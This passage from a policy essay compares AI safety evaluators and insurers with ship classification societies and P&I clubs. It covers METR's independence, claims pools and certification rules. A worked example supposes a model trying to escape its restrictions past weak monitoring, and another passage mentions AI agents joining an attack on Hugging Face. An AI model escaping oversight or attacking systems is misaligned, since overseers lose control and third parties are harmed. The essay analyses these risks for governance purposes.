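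METR is a nonprofit, so it may worry more about losing access than about losing fees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied to it.

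METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that these ties have not silenced METR. The point about authority is harder to answer. When a shipowner leaves a classification society, the insurer must be told and may end the cover, but Anthropic could end METR's access without a similar consequence.

The ties also exist because few people know how to do this work. Benton (2026) explains his move from Anthropic to METR in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Lloyd's Register faced the same problem in the 1830s, when it appointed a Sunderland shipbuilder to survey ships at Sunderland. Requiring people to wait before moving from a developer to an evaluator would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also keep experienced people out of evaluation while they are scarce.

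### Claims records and pools

P&I clubs set a fleet's premiums mainly by its past claims. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, claims from two years ago would involve agents that could handle tasks only a sixty-fourth as long. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use test results instead of a claims record, as cyber insurers can with simulated attacks. Insurers would then depend on the kind of evaluations that METR and Anthropic find hard to interpret.

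A pool can plan for large claims if it has many members and their accidents are independent. If 1,000 members each have a 1 per cent chance of a claim in any year, the pool should expect about ten claims a year, and between four and sixteen in roughly nineteen years out of twenty. It can set members' contributions accordingly.

Suppose the pool consists of five AI developers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of causing $50 billion in damage. In about 95 years out of 100, nobody makes a claim. If each developer pays its expected cost of $500 million a year, the pool needs twenty years to save enough for one loss, and that loss could come in the first year.

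AI accidents may be less independent than shipping accidents. One ship hitting a bridge doesn't cause others to do the same, although ships of the same design can share a weakness, as the *Erika* and its sister ships did. Copies of an AI model share all their weaknesses. Benton writes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Pooling the users of AI, as Afroze proposes, would bring in many more members, but a defect in one provider's models could still affect many of them at once. If the three dominant providers had equal market shares, such a defect could affect over a quarter of a typical pool.

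Some possible losses from AI are too large for any insurance pool to cover. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Sixteen trillion dollars is nearly 5,000 times the $3.35 billion limit on the International Group's reinsurance. Even the American terrorism insurance programme, in which the government shares the cost, limits total payments to $100 billion a year.

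The oil pollution treaty, which caps liability and provides a fund for larger spills, may be a more useful model for AI than the pools. It fits Trout's finding that insurance works best as a safety measure when the law holds one party liable or requires no proof of fault. Companies that buy AI services could contribute to a similar fund, as oil receivers do. The fund would help compensate victims, but limiting developers' liability would give them less reason to prevent the worst losses.

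### Who could turn a developer away

A tanker has to enter ports to earn money. CSIS points out that nearly all major oil terminals require P&I cover, which is why the loss of cover stopped so many tankers from carrying Iranian crude in 2012. AI developers reach most of their customers over the internet, so no single party can keep them from doing business for lack of insurance the way a port can with a tanker.

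| Who could refuse | What it could refuse | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Public contracts, or permission to sell a model | Foreign models that people can still reach online |
| Cloud providers | Computing power | Developers with their own data centres |
| Business customers | To buy from an uncertified developer | Harm to people who aren't customers |

Governments have the strongest powers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. According to CSIS, the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, so a government can already act against a particular model. Tying that power to a certificate would be a further step.

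Cloud providers could act faster, but some have a conflict of interest. Google, for example, sells computing power and also develops frontier models, so enforcing certificates could mean refusing to serve a competitor. A private company may also refuse service without a fair procedure. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The cut-off disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could object only through an online form.

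Business customers may be the most willing to ask for a certificate. According to CSIS, companies routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant insurance. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90 per cent of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to frontier AI risk. But customers ask for such proof to protect themselves, and may not care about risks to strangers. They may also accept an uncertified model if it is cheap enough, as refineries in China and India accept oil from tankers without club cover.

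None of these checks works well for a model that never reaches the market. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", which the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web. A ship has to call at ports to earn money, but a developer can benefit from an unreleased model by using it for research. A certificate would have to cover the whole company to include such a model, and a government or insurer would have to require it before any product went on sale.

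Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run a copy, and withdrawing the certificate doesn't stop anyone from using those copies. A port can refuse a bad ship on its next visit, whereas refusing an open model is only effective before release. Weil would have the insurer reassess the developer before release, but the insurer would then be covering harm by users whom neither it nor the developer could monitor.

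A developer could also move abroad. Shipowners have long been free to choose a foreign flag, but they must still satisfy the ports where they trade. Similarly, if a large market required a certificate from every seller, a developer that moved its headquarters would still need one to sell there. A rule that covered only domestic companies would encourage them to leave. Even the broader rule would work only if developers needed that market, and the shadow fleet shows that some shipowners can do without the strictest ports.

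### One costly fix under four rules

As an example with invented figures, suppose evaluator A finds that a developer's monitoring would miss many attempts by a new model to escape its restrictions. A orders a fix that would cost $80 million, mostly from delaying the release by six weeks. A estimates that without the fix, the model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion in damage over the next year, an expected loss of $200 million. The developer thinks A is far too pessimistic. Evaluator B would accept a $10 million fix.

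If the developer can freely choose its evaluator, it replaces A with B and saves $70 million, minus the cost of introducing B to its systems. Free choice does prevent an incompetent evaluator from holding up a release indefinitely. But B knows why A lost the contract, and if A had four clients paying equal fees, it has lost a quarter of its income. The next time A finds a similar fault, it may order the cheaper fix.

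A second rule could require the old certifier to give the new one its test results, its order to fix the problem and its reasons, much as IACS now requires when a ship changes society. The new certifier couldn't claim ignorance, and an insurer that saw the file could ask why it had relaxed the order. If the developer also couldn't leave until the old certifier confirmed that any overdue fix was complete, switching after the deadline would gain the developer nothing. It could still switch the day before the deadline, and the new certifier would still decide what counted as an adequate fix.

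Passing safety findings from one evaluator to the next is harder for AI than for ships. A corroded frame stays in the ship until someone replaces it, but an AI developer could retrain its model and argue that the earlier findings no longer applied. An order to fix the model's monitoring would therefore have to apply to the company and its later models until an evaluator had tested the new monitoring. Passing on the findings would also give more people the details of how to defeat the old monitoring, which might still be running.

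Under a third rule, the insurer appoints A and the developer can't dismiss it. A's independence then depends on how much the insurer could lose. The largest specialised policies that CSIS found cover $50 million, so a 1 per cent chance of a full payout costs the insurer $500,000 on average. Adding $500,000 to the premium would not persuade the developer to spend $80 million on the fix. The extra premium would equal the cost of the fix only if the policy covered $8 billion, 160 times as much.

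The insurer can also exclude this kind of harm from the policy, which is easier than arguing with the developer about a fix but leaves the public with neither the fix nor the cover. If the insurer does insist on the fix, the developer can look for a different insurer. When P&I clubs expelled fleets, those fleets easily found cover elsewhere.

Finally, a state agency could assign certifier A and pay it from a levy on all developers. The developer could no longer threaten A's income or escape A by changing insurer. But if A is wrong, the developer loses $80 million without a second opinion. It would need a quick appeal to somebody who understood the evidence, and Weil doubts governments can reliably provide one. The agency might also defend A after an accident because it had chosen A, much as the Bahamas had a stake in its verdict on ABS.

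If a state agency appoints the evaluator, developers can't directly choose a lenient one. But the agency would still have to choose from the same small group of specialists, many of whom have friends or former colleagues at the developers.

### Would insurers judge better than paid evaluators?

Weil argues that competition makes evaluators accurate only if they lose something when they make mistakes. His examples include the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate cars, and the boiler inspection schemes that insurers created.

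The P&I clubs give this argument some support, because they began their own surveys when they came to doubt the ones owners paid for. But the *Erika* and the *Prestige* both had P&I cover when they broke up, so having money at risk did not lead their clubs to reject them in time. The *Erika*'s club paid only a tenth of the compensation, which fits Weil's own warning that for extreme losses insurers have "no more at stake than a paid auditor".

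In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical that insurers would make AI safer, citing the record of cyber insurance. Trout summarises the wider case against insurers as regulators, which is that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, failed to coordinate, and even encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

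CSIS credits cyber insurers with shaping corporate security, first through their questionnaires and later through outside assessments. But it also finds that the market matured without insurers being able to verify customers' controls well enough to keep risk in check. Both findings can be true, because a company can change the practices it reports on a questionnaire without changing its actual practices.

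Unlike cyber insurers, the clubs could require class, see the society's records and send a surveyor aboard. This suggests that the failures of cyber insurance may be partly due to a lack of inspections, and that AI insurers could do better if they had them. But the P&I record also supports the sceptics. Shipowners seldom get lower premiums for choosing a stricter society, and after a century and a half of claims the clubs still could not show that substandard ships cost them more.

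Trout replies to the sceptics that results depend on the kind of risk and market structure, so he favours a specialised mutual for catastrophes. A sole insurer need not cut prices to win customers. The International Group is a close but imperfect precedent. Its clubs are specialised mutuals, and together they cover so much of the world's fleet that an owner who rejects their common rules on class has few equally good alternatives.

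The Group's financial discipline on shipowners is also weakest for catastrophes. Trout lists the tools insurers use to keep customers careful, including deductibles, premiums based on individual risk, monitoring, and the right to refuse claims. The clubs have all of these, but they leave most of a very large claim out of the owner's claims record. A mutual for AI developers would have to charge for catastrophic risk before any catastrophe had happened, using evaluations whose meaning is still disputed.

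An AI mutual would also have to keep each developer's confidential information from the other members, who would own the mutual and sit on its board. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and the redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. P&I clubs leave judgements about members to professional managers, and an AI mutual would have to do the same. Its members would then be liable for one another's catastrophes without being able to see the evidence on how likely those catastrophes were.
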